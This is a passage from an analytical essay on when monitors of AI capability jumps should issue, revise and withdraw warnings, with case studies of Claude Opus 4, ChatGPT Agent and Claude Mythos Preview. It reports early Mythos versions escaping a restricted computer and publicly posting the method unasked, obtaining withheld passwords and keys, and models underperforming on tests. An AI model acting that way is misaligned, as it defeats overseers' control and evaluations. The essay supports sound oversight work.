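The monitor can also warn when the outside replication finishes on day 14. The loss from delay is then 0.39 and the loss from false alarms is 0.07, for a total of 0.46. If F is 1, warning on day 14 is slightly worse than warning on day 3.5, but it becomes the best choice once F exceeds about 1.5. Waiting for the human baselines is better only if F is above about 11. A monitor that is concerned about false alarms should therefore usually wait for one more good check, but rarely for all of them.

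These results depend heavily on when the harm begins. Suppose the model launches in 14 days and the only danger is customer misuse. The daily harm is the same as before but starts on day 14. The loss is now 0.27 for warning on day 3.5, 0.07 for warning after the replication, and 0.78 for waiting until day 42. The monitor should wait for the replication, because delay causes no harm in the first two weeks.

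If the danger is that the model speeds up AI research inside the company, a monitor should not assume that a launch date gives it time to confirm the jump, because staff may use the model for months before launch. It should first check where the model is already in use.

### When another check is worth its delay

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of information as the expected benefit from a more precise estimate or a lower chance of deciding wrongly. A check has no such value if none of its possible results would change the decision.

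Suppose a monitor puts the probability that a jump is real at 52%, and its threshold for warning is 20%. It could run a weak check that would halve the odds if the jump failed it. A failure would lower the probability to 35%, still above the threshold, and a pass would raise it. The monitor would warn either way, so waiting for the result would only add delay.

If a real jump always passes the check, the monitor should wait for the result when

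chance that the check stops a false alarm × F > p × harm done while the check runs

The two quick checks easily meet this condition. They stop a false alarm in 44% of cases, which prevents 0.44 units of harm on average, while the delay causes 0.10. The replication does not meet it. It takes another 10.5 days after the quick checks, and that delay does 1 unit of harm if the jump is real. On average, the replication would prevent 0.35 units of harm and cause 0.52.

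Warning at 52% carries an average false-alarm loss of 0.48, so even a perfect check cannot prevent more loss than that. Each day of waiting adds a loss of about 0.05, so after about ten days, waiting has caused more loss than the check could prevent. The monitor can therefore rule out slow checks without first estimating their accuracy.

At a lower probability, the replication would be worth waiting for. Pauker and Kassirer described two further thresholds for a doctor who can order one more test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the doctor should rule out the disease if its probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and order the test if it is in between. With the numbers above, a monitor that has just finished the quick checks should drop the matter if the probability of a real jump is below about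 9%, warn if it is above about 42%, and wait for the replication if it is in between. The 9% figure assumes that a real jump would come to light by day 42 even if the monitor dismissed it.

These limits change with circumstances. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the treatment threshold is lower for a severely ill patient and shifts if the patient gets better or worse. Similarly, if a developer brings a launch forward while a replication is running, the monitor should redo the calculation and may need to warn before the result arrives.

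Hagiwara and colleagues included the cost of delay when they calculated the value of information. In their two illustrative examples of chemical testing, a test's speed strongly affected its value, even when the faster test reduced uncertainty less. The examples rest on simplified assumptions, so they don't show how much speed is worth in AI testing. But they support a practice monitors can adopt now, comparing checks by what can be learned from them before the decision date instead of what can be learned eventually.

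The slower checks are still useful after an early warning. The monitor can continue them, and recipients can use the results to decide whether to keep or drop their precautions.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of a scientific review that began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, called it the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. But waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make a risk impossible to reduce if AI capabilities leap suddenly.

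Bengio and colleagues kept the term in the 2026 edition and gave several reasons why evidence arrives late. Pre-release test scores do not reliably predict what a model does in real use. Developers keep much of what they know private. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. The review makes no policy recommendations, and people who accept its description of the dilemma still disagree about which mistake to risk.

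The case for precaution rests on harms too severe to wait for before acting. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers handle most AI risks by releasing systems in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. They reject this approach for harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists had to rule that out by theoretical analysis, because an experiment could have caused the disaster. For such harms, H is so large that even a small p can justify action.

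Reassuring test results also deserve less weight than alarming ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, and that in experiments some have underperformed on tests. Bova and colleagues treat the danger a tester detects as a lower bound on the actual danger. The more danger the tests miss, the longer a monitor may delay a warning if it waits for conclusive evidence.

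The case against acting early is that weak evidence produces bad policy. Shah and colleagues themselves write that premature rules often backfire, losing benefits without reducing harm, and cite the deregulation of airlines, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe. AI rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power may be another example. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer. Bengio and colleagues note that this could make the thresholds less effective, yet a threshold already in law may be slow to change.

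False alarms also use up attention, because people who learn that dramatic claims about AI usually collapse within weeks may ignore one that holds up. Those who want to act early answer that a monitor can lose trust by staying silent too, and that a false alarm does little harm if the response is temporary. Their opponents reply that temporary measures tend to become permanent. They add that if H is large enough, the rule justifies warning about every signal, which would make the warnings uninformative.

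The objection about constant warnings is a good reason to run the quick checks first. In the example, they reduce false warnings from 71 of every 100 warnings to 27 of 56. If lost trust raises F from 1 to 5, as in the pessimistic case above, the average loss is 1.44 for warning on day 3.5, 0.75 for warning on day 14, and 1.16 for waiting for all four checks. So even with a severe penalty for lost trust, it is better to wait two weeks before warning than to wait six.

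The argument from bad policy is weaker when applied to warnings. Airline deregulation is evidence about lasting rules for a whole industry, but it is little help in deciding whether an evaluator should tell a government that a new model may be unusually good at hacking. The two sides would probably agree more often if they discussed one response at a time.

### Reversible and irreversible responses

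A response that is easy to undo has a low F, so a monitor or developer can justify it on weaker evidence. The table shows when to act in the four-check example for different values of F, with the harm of a 42-day delay held at 4. The placement of responses in the last column is rough and assumes that each would prevent the same amount of harm.

| Cost of a false alarm (F) | Best time to act | Possible response |
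|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | At once | A private message to the developer or a government contact |
| 0.2 to 1.5 | After the two quick checks, day 3.5 | A public provisional warning, or a short delay to a launch |
| 1.5 to 11 | After the replication, day 14 | Withdrawing a model that many people already depend on |
| Above 11 | After the human baselines, day 42 | A permanent ban, or a law that is hard to repeal |

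A monitor can therefore send a private message on the first day, publish a provisional warning on the fourth, and wait for the slow checks to finish before making the case for legislation. People who argue about whether "the evidence is strong enough" often treat these three decisions as one.

Releasing a model can be irreversible too. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, and that users can remove safeguards from such a model more easily. A developer that delays a release unnecessarily for two weeks loses two weeks, but it cannot undo a release that turns out to be dangerous. Unconfirmed signs of a dangerous jump are therefore a much stronger reason to delay publishing weights than to delay an online service that the developer can switch off.

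Some responses are harder to reverse than they look. A developer that plans to restrict a model for two weeks may leave the restriction in place because nobody has the job of lifting it, and a government agency may hesitate to admit that its emergency rule was a mistake. An expiry date keeps F low by ending the measure automatically unless someone renews it. A public warning is also only partly reversible, since the monitor can correct its statement but cannot reach everyone who acted on it. Careful wording and a prompt retraction reduce the resulting harm but don't eliminate it.

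### Safety buffers

A monitor or developer can avoid some of these hurried decisions by setting the alarm well below the dangerous level. This gap, called a safety buffer, is meant to leave time for checks and safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. A delay during that time does little or no harm, as in the example of the model whose launch was two weeks away.

To set the warning threshold, the monitor adds up the time it needs and works backwards from the dangerous level:

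warning threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^(time needed ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a model would become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month. The monitor tests every 30 days, needs 42 days for checks, and expects the developer to take 60 days to put safeguards in place, for a total of 132 days. If the frontier time horizon doubles every 110 days, it grows 2.3-fold in that period, so the warning threshold should be about 70 hours.

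A buffer shrinks if the doubling time gets shorter and the threshold stays the same. A monitor that made the same calculation with the older doubling time of 196 days would have set its threshold at 100 hours. At today's pace, the frontier goes from 100 hours to 160 in about 75 days, so its warning would come almost two months too late.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) used a buffer to cover the gap between rounds of testing. The company promised to design "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass before it reached a Critical Capability Level, the point at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. According to Shah and colleagues, developers set such buffers either in months or in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. They then choose a test score that indicates a model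 is one buffer away from the dangerous level. A buffer in effective compute still works if a company suddenly trains much larger models, whereas one in months depends on a steady pace. But building safeguards takes calendar time, so a developer that uses effective compute must also forecast how fast it will use up the buffer.

The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April. It calls the alarm level an alert threshold and bases it on test scores, expert judgement and other information. When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Google may test more often or adjust its thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate. The April version also added Tracked Capability Levels, with proportionate safeguards, for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches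 a critical level.

The framework also lets Google update the alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious. But a developer under pressure to launch could use the same provision to dismiss a valid alert. An outside reviewer who sees the evidence for each change would make that harder.

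In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that anyone can know whether a buffer is large enough. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic AI risks. A buffer relies on precursor abilities, the weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous one. The monitor has to assume that a model cannot become dangerous without these skills, and that the gap between them and the dangerous ability is wide enough for a test to fall inside it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no existing method can predict the size of the gap, or even whether there is one. The precursors and the dangerous ability might arise together from the same improvement, or a small increase in scale might take a model from few of the precursors to all of them.

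Shah and colleagues reply that they expect no large jumps in general ability as long as computing power and research effort increase gradually, a view they call approximate continuity. Average scores across many tasks have usually followed predictable curves. Apparent leaps on single tasks rarely exceed 50 percentage points, and many come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement because it gives no credit for partly correct answers. They found only a few published cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% on a task, and the two they describe each followed a roughly tenfold increase in training compute.

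This is good evidence about general ability but weaker evidence about a single dangerous skill, which is what a buffer usually guards against. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that individual tasks are harder to predict than averages. They also warn that outsiders might discover a new way of using a model that suddenly makes already released systems much more capable. Their assumption concerns computing power and research effort, and it doesn't limit how fast those grow. The steep rise in OpenAI's hacking scores in 2025 took only three months. However much inputs increased during that time, a monitor with a three-month buffer would have had to respond within those three months.

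A capability jump is also the event most likely to use up a buffer. If a model arrives with twice the time horizon that the trend predicted, it has covered 110 days of ordinary growth in one step. That leaves 22 days of a 132-day buffer, too few for the six-week check. A cautious monitor could allow for one such doubling by halving its warning threshold from 70 hours to 35. But with the frontier at about 40 hours, the best models would already have crossed that threshold, and the developer would have to start work on safeguards now. This may be right for a severe danger, but for a milder one, the harm from restricting many harmless models could easily exceed the benefit of the extra time.

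Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to state their assumptions about the gap, justify them to outside experts, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. They believe that nobody can currently justify these assumptions robustly, in which case applying the standard strictly would stop frontier training. A less drastic version would require a developer to publish the size of its buffer and the largest jump it could absorb. If a new model exceeded that jump, the developer would put temporary safeguards in place before the slow checks finished, because the jump would have used up the time reserved for them.

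## Cases in which developers acted on incomplete evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI have both put safeguards on a model before they knew whether it needed them. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, in each case because the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. In April 2026, Anthropic went further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability.

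### Claude Opus 4

At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on dangerous capabilities, sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under ASL-2. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and theft of model weights. It is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

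The clearest signal came from a small uplift trial described in Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. The ratio for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been 1.53. Anthropic treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable and 5 or more as a significant added risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

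That was a sensible way to read such a small trial. The ratio would have been 2.8 if the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. Anthropic gives a spread of 13 points for each group. If that is the standard deviation between participants, the average of nine people has a standard error of about 4 points, so a difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

The other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, just above the level Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous ability. Its score of 0.72 on another meant that more testing was needed. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about bioweapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, and every participant in the uplift trial made critical errors.

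When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it had done enough testing to rule out the need for ASL-4 but was still investigating whether the model needed ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. The company wanted the ASL-3 protections working before a model definitely needed them, and expected to improve them through use. It had decided on this approach after launching Sonnet 3.7, which gave it a head start.

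Anthropic called its decision to activate ASL-3 protections proactive, but its policy gave it little choice. *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the higher standard also applies when the company has not yet determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic could therefore have avoided the safeguards only by delaying the launch until more tests had shown that the model didn't need them.

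The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions and, by Anthropic's account, moderately increase the computing needed. Anthropic can exempt organisations it has vetted. It also used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems, which would slow any attempt to copy the model's weights. The company said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests cleared the model.

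Later evidence has not settled whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether tests like Anthropic's measure the danger. Anthropic was also unsure how uplift in its own trial would translate to the real world.

### ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, can browse the web, run programs and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk, meaning it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and called the decision precautionary.

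*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside review, found that the agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, so the scores showed no capability jump. But OpenAI listed two new risks: the agent had a terminal for running commands, and OpenAI expected it to reach more users than the company's earlier browsing tool. Monitoring based only on test scores would have missed the reason for concern if these risks mattered a great deal. Otherwise, OpenAI's caution came three months late, because it had released o3 in April without the High label.

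OpenAI had run its standard tests but had not established whether the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It added safeguards immediately. *GPT Agent is standing by* quotes the company's list, which includes always-on classifiers, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and training the model to refuse requests with both harmless and harmful uses. These refusals inevitably affect some legitimate biologists, but OpenAI could later loosen the filters if it found them unnecessary.

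The decision also meant that OpenAI had to show its safeguards kept this model safe, whereas it had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. An outside reviewer therefore has to test whether the safeguards work, even if nobody ever determines how capable the model is.

In *Risky Business*, the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, praised the decision as an example for other developers. In August OpenAI gave the same label to its next main reasoning model, and again acknowledged, in *GPT-5*, that there was no definitive evidence. It is still unclear whether either model crossed the threshold.

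### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much more direct evidence about Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model, published on 7 April, reports that it could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks on its own. Opus 4.6, the previous best model, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably in a test based on the same flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed. Almost all of its successes used the same two flaws, but it still beat the older models after Anthropic removed those two from the test.

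Outside testers had also tried an early version, which was the first model to complete a simulated company-network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. The simulations also lacked active defenders. Nobody yet knew how well the model would do against well-protected targets, and Anthropic had not finished the safeguards needed for a public release.

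Anthropic did not wait for either, because a general release would have given attackers the same skills as defenders on the same day. It gave access to partners in its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. The programme had about 50 partner organisations until an expansion in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict access.

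Anthropic was less cautious about its own use of the model. Staff had begun using an early version on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. In one test, an early version broke out of a restricted computer as instructed, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Other early versions obtained passwords and keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and admitted that it had not known how risky those versions were when it deployed them. The review missed the problem, partly because Anthropic's automated tests poorly imitated long working sessions on networked computers.

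Outsiders soon questioned how good the model was at hacking. *How good is Mythos?*, a May analysis that used only published scores, put it less than a month ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tests and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

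Epoch AI's estimate is the better one. Some of the scores in circulation came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the best models. The May analysis relied heavily on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%, but Epoch AI considered that test essentially saturated. Newer tests showed a wide gap in exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). The UK's AI Security Institute also found that the April version completed the institute's hardest simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

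It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview's release. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much of the increase may have come from more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used code library that other AI tools had already checked.

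### The dispute over the size of the jump

Anthropic also reported a jump in general ability on its internal index, the AECI. Progress appeared to have sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model marked the end of the old trend. Anthropic warned that the faster pace might not last and that the model's score was very uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it.

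The jump looks much smaller when the comparison includes other companies. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's own trend, but only one or two months ahead on the public ECI. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been behind on the public ECI, so part of the apparent jump may have been catching up.

Even a lead of one or two months depends on the date assigned to the model. *How good is Mythos?* used the announcement date for Mythos Preview and the general release date for every other model. Anthropic did not make a model of this class generally available until 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, and using that date would eliminate the lead. A monitor concerned about use inside the company would instead count from February, which adds six weeks to the lead, but it would also need the internal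 dates of the other models.

The jump may also have come from a larger model. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview should have been above the trend because it gained from its size as well as from the usual improvements over time. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests that it was about five times as large. But price is a poor guide to size, since Mythos Preview's successor came out in June at less than half the price.

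Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, provides better evidence. Anthropic placed it only about one point above the old AECI trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. If a new method had improved all of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 would probably have scored further above the trend. It therefore seems more likely that Mythos Preview's jump had a one-off cause, such as a larger model.

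Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by human researchers. It had interviewed the people involved but kept the details private. It concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. Todd also thought AI help was too small to explain the jump, and considered catching up or an unusually large training run more likely explanations.

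Tuning to benchmarks or memorised answers could explain some of the gain. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI had found serious faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The model failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed more than 50 of the faulty ones, some of which required details missing from the instructions. Anthropic used ratings from an AI judge to argue that memorisation was not the main reason for its gains on such tests. The judge rated memorisation as more likely on SWE-bench Pro, which was designed to avoid leaked answers, than on SWE-bench Verified, so either SWE-bench Pro had leaked too or the judge was unreliable.

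The effect on the model's overall score is probably small. Without SWE-bench Pro, the higher of the two public ECI estimates in *How good is Mythos?* would fall by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress at the Epoch AI rate of 14 points a year. The AECI may be more affected, because most of its benchmarks are internal and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's training favours them.

The case for the restriction rested on working attacks, which are equally dangerous whether they come from a larger model or a better method, so none of these explanations weakens it. The cause does matter for forecasting, because a company can repeat a better method more easily than a fivefold increase in size.

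### The three decisions compared

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT Agent | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Uplift of 2.53 times in a small trial; better virology scores | Scores similar to o3's, but with new tools and wider reach | Working attacks on major browsers and operating systems |
| Finished checks | Tests that ruled out ASL-4 | Standard tests of dangerous capabilities | Internal and outside cybersecurity tests |
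| Unfinished checks | Whether the model needed ASL-3 | Whether it could help a novice cause severe harm | Performance against well-defended targets; safeguards for public use |
| Reason for not waiting | To have safeguards working before they were essential | Possible severe biological harm | To give defenders a head start |
| Action | Classifiers and tighter security | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring | Access for about 50 organisations |
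| Main cost | Blocked legitimate questions, extra computing | Blocked legitimate questions, extra computing | No general access for 63 days; lost sales |
| Could the developer undo it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by widening access |
| Later evidence | Unsettled | Unsettled | Large jump in exploit development; smaller and disputed jump in general ability |

### Whether precaution was cheap

In the two biological cases, precaution may have saved the developers money, because Anthropic and OpenAI could launch their products without first proving them harmless, which might have taken months. They paid for extra computing and staff, and the precautions blocked some users' legitimate questions. Under the decision rule, this is a small burden for a false alarm, so acting on weak evidence was reasonable. But the estimate of that burden comes largely from the companies, which have less reason to count the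 time biologists lose to mistaken refusals.

The Mythos restriction had much greater drawbacks because it was so broad. The danger was in cybersecurity, but people outside the programme also lost access to the best available model for programming and research. Smaller software makers also had to look for flaws in their own products with weaker models while Anthropic's partners used the stronger one.

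The cost to Anthropic is harder to estimate. It gave up sales and promised $100 million in credits, but the credits cost it only the computing needed to honor them. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At the June prices of $10 and $50, the tokens covered by the credits would have cost $40 million.

Commercial motives could explain part of the choice. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its abilities, and some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Computing power was also scarce. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, and doubts that it had enough computing power to sustain that growth. A company in that position gives up less by holding back an expensive model, because it may not have been able to serve many more customers.

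But the restriction also gave OpenAI time to sell GPT-5.5 against Anthropic's weaker public models, and Epoch AI's analysis supports Anthropic's main claim about exploits. The evidence can be right even if Anthropic's motives were mixed, but mixed motives are a reason for outsiders to test the capability themselves and to be careful about assuming that Anthropic would make the same choice if it had spare computing capacity.

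Anthropic relaxed the Mythos restriction in steps. In early June it expanded the programme to about 200 organisations, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5 passes certain requests, including some on cybersecurity and biology, to the older Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had always made wider access depend on better safeguards. The two months therefore gave Anthropic time to replace a ban on nearly everyone with a filter on the riskiest requests.

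Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, stayed restricted to vetted partners, and Anthropic did not fully control when they could use it. According to updates on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only after the government had lifted export controls and given its approval. A developer that expects to reverse a precaution quickly should consider that a government may take over the decision.

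Developers extended their biology safeguards to later models. OpenAI applied its precaution to GPT-5 within weeks, and Anthropic was still filtering biology requests when it released Fable 5 a year after Opus 4. This fits the warning that temporary measures tend to become permanent, but stronger models may also have made the safeguards more necessary. To distinguish between these explanations, a developer would have to finish the checks it had skipped, which it has little incentive to do once the product is selling.

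### The cases nobody hears about

These decisions are known because the companies announced them. A developer that saw a similar signal and ignored it would have little reason to say so, and some developers may never have looked for one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. A company that ran no such trial could not have seen the signal that prompted Anthropic to act.

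Choosing different cases would also make precaution look worse. OpenAI held back GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019 because it did not know what effects the model might have. In *Claude Mythos*, his earlier review of the system card, Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight, though he thinks the concern was reasonable at the time.

Three cases are far too few to estimate how often precaution is justified. Even if later evidence had proved all three decisions right, most such decisions could still be mistaken. If 63% were, three chosen at random would all be right about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). These three are also not a random sample, since they come from two companies that publish unusually long safety reports.

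The absence of a disaster does not prove that the safeguards worked, because there might have been no disaster without them. The best test would be a similar model released without the same restrictions. GPT-5.5 went on general sale, but it was much worse than Mythos Preview at developing exploits. The fact that it did not cause a wave of catastrophic cyberattacks, which sceptics cite, is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

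## How to issue a provisional warning and revise it

Anthropic and OpenAI could act on incomplete evidence because they controlled the models. An outside monitor can usually only warn other people, but it can decide whom to warn, how much to ask of them and when to revise the warning.

### Three levels of warning

In the four-check example, a monitor that sends one warning after the two quick checks has an average loss of 0.37 units, mostly from false alarms. False alarms cause large losses because everyone responds in full to a jump that is only slightly more likely than not to be real. The monitor can reduce the loss by sending several warnings and requesting a larger response as the evidence improves.

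Suppose a private notice on the first day lets the developer prevent 20% of the harm from delay, and wastes 0.05 units of effort if the jump is false. A provisional warning after the quick checks prevents another 70%, and wastes 0.25 units if the jump is false, because the steps it calls for are all easy to undo. Only a confirmed warning can prevent the remaining 10%.

| Warning | Sent | Average loss from delay | Average loss from false alarms |
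|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | Day 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Provisional warning | Day 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Confirmed warning | Day 42 | 0.12 | 0 |

The total is 0.29, about a fifth less than with a single warning. But the three warnings help only if people act before confirmation. If people left more than about 17% of the prevention until day 42, the three warnings would do worse than the single one. A monitor should therefore ask recipients in advance what they would do on provisional evidence.

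The table below sets out the three levels for the four-check example, counting days from the first surprising score.

| | Private notice | Provisional warning | Confirmed public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | A surprising score from a known model and test, with no obvious clerical error | Passes on the quick checks, and a probability above the threshold set in advance | Passes on every check the monitor listed at the start |
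| Recipients | Those who can run checks: the developer's safety team, an evaluator with access, a government institute | Those who must prepare: whoever decides on the release, a government contact, defenders in the affected field | Everyone, including legislators and other developers |
| Response asked for | Keep the stored answers and transcripts, give access, run the quick checks | Precautions that are easy to undo, each with an expiry date | Lasting safeguards or rules |
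| Next decision | Day 4: upgrade or withdraw | Day 14: revise or withdraw. Day 42: confirm or withdraw | Review after six months, or at once if someone finds an error |

A provisional warning can be public, since the monitor can't write to each software maker when thousands of them have to prepare. Private circulation makes more sense when describing the ability would help attackers, or when only the developer can do anything about it.

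A monitor's list of contacts can include the developer's outside evaluators. When Anthropic announced METR's new access in October, it said that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as its evaluators. Someone with doubts about a Claude model therefore has three outside groups to ask, although confidentiality may limit what they can say.

A monitor doesn't have to go through the levels one at a time. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights tomorrow, the private notice and the provisional warning should go out together.

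### What a provisional warning must contain

A provisional warning needs six things:

- the result, including the model version, the test, the score and what the trend predicted;
- the checks done and their results, and the checks outstanding with a due date for each;
- the probability that the jump is real, as a number, and where that number comes from;
- the innocent explanations that are still open;
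- the results that would lead the monitor to withdraw the warning;
- what each recipient should do, and when the request expires.

Some recipients of a warning can quickly check explanations that the monitor hasn't ruled out, which is a reason to include them even if they weaken the message. For example, if a larger computing budget could explain the score, the developer can probably look up the budget in an hour.

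Recipients also need to know what evidence the monitor saw and who could change the text. Jurkovic and colleagues give this information at the top of their review of Anthropic's risk report. They call the review relatively lightweight, name their only source, and explain what they changed after the company commented.

Here is a notice for the four-check example, sent after the transcript reading and the held-out tasks. The model and figures are invented.

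> This is version 1 of provisional warning 2027-01, issued on 7 January 2027 to the developer's safety and release teams and our contact at the government's AI institute. Model X may be much better at hacking than the trend predicted, and we think there is a 52% chance that this jump is real. On 4 January the developer reported that Model X had solved 50% of a public set of hacking tasks that take experts about 16 hours each, compared with the 30% predicted by the trend. We read the transcripts of the successes and found no cheating that would explain the gain. Model X then solved 15 of our 30 private tasks, while its predecessor solved 8. The gain could still come from a larger computing budget, the developer's testing software, well-hidden cheating, or tasks that take people less time than we assumed. Our probability relies on rough estimates of how often false jumps pass the first two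 checks. An outside group will report on its replication by 18 January, and we expect new human completion times by 15 February. We ask the developer not to publish the model's weights and to give access only to vetted users. This request lapses on 18 January unless we renew it. We also ask the developer to tell us how much computing the model used on each task. We will raise the probability to about 80% if the replication succeeds and withdraw this warning if it fails, and we will send the update to everyone who received this notice. We tested the model through an account that the developer provided, but the developer did not review or redact this notice.

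The probability comes near the top because some recipients will read no further, as one critic feared about METR's chart of pretraining loss.

### Revising and withdrawing a warning

A monitor that issues provisional warnings when it estimates a 52% chance of a capability jump will later withdraw about 48 of every 100, if its estimates are well calibrated. It should tell recipients this before sending the first warning. If it never withdraws a warning, it is probably waiting too long to warn or not finishing its checks.

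The monitor should send an update on every date it promised, even if nothing has changed. If the replication is inconclusive, the probability stays at 52% and the monitor has to decide whether to renew its requests. It should give a reason for each renewal.

The size of the jump reported in a warning may also need correcting. Someone who warned in December 2024 about the 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 on FrontierMath should have lowered the figure to 10% in April 2025 and kept the warning, because even 10% was a large jump.

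A withdrawal should go to everyone who received the original, by the same route, with the reason and the precautions that can now end. If the replication in the example fails, the second version could be this short:

> We withdraw provisional warning 2027-01. An outside group gave Model X and its predecessor the same computing budget and found no gain beyond the trend. Please end the precautions we requested on 7 January.

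Each public warning should have one permanent page, with its current status at the top and older versions below. If a warning has been withdrawn, a reader who follows a link from an old news story will then see the withdrawal first. The monitor should keep the withdrawn text available, because deleting it makes it harder to learn from the mistake.

If a capability jump was real but the warning ends because the developer has added safeguards, the monitor should mark the warning as confirmed and closed. Marking it as withdrawn would make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

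### How gravitational-wave astronomers issue alerts

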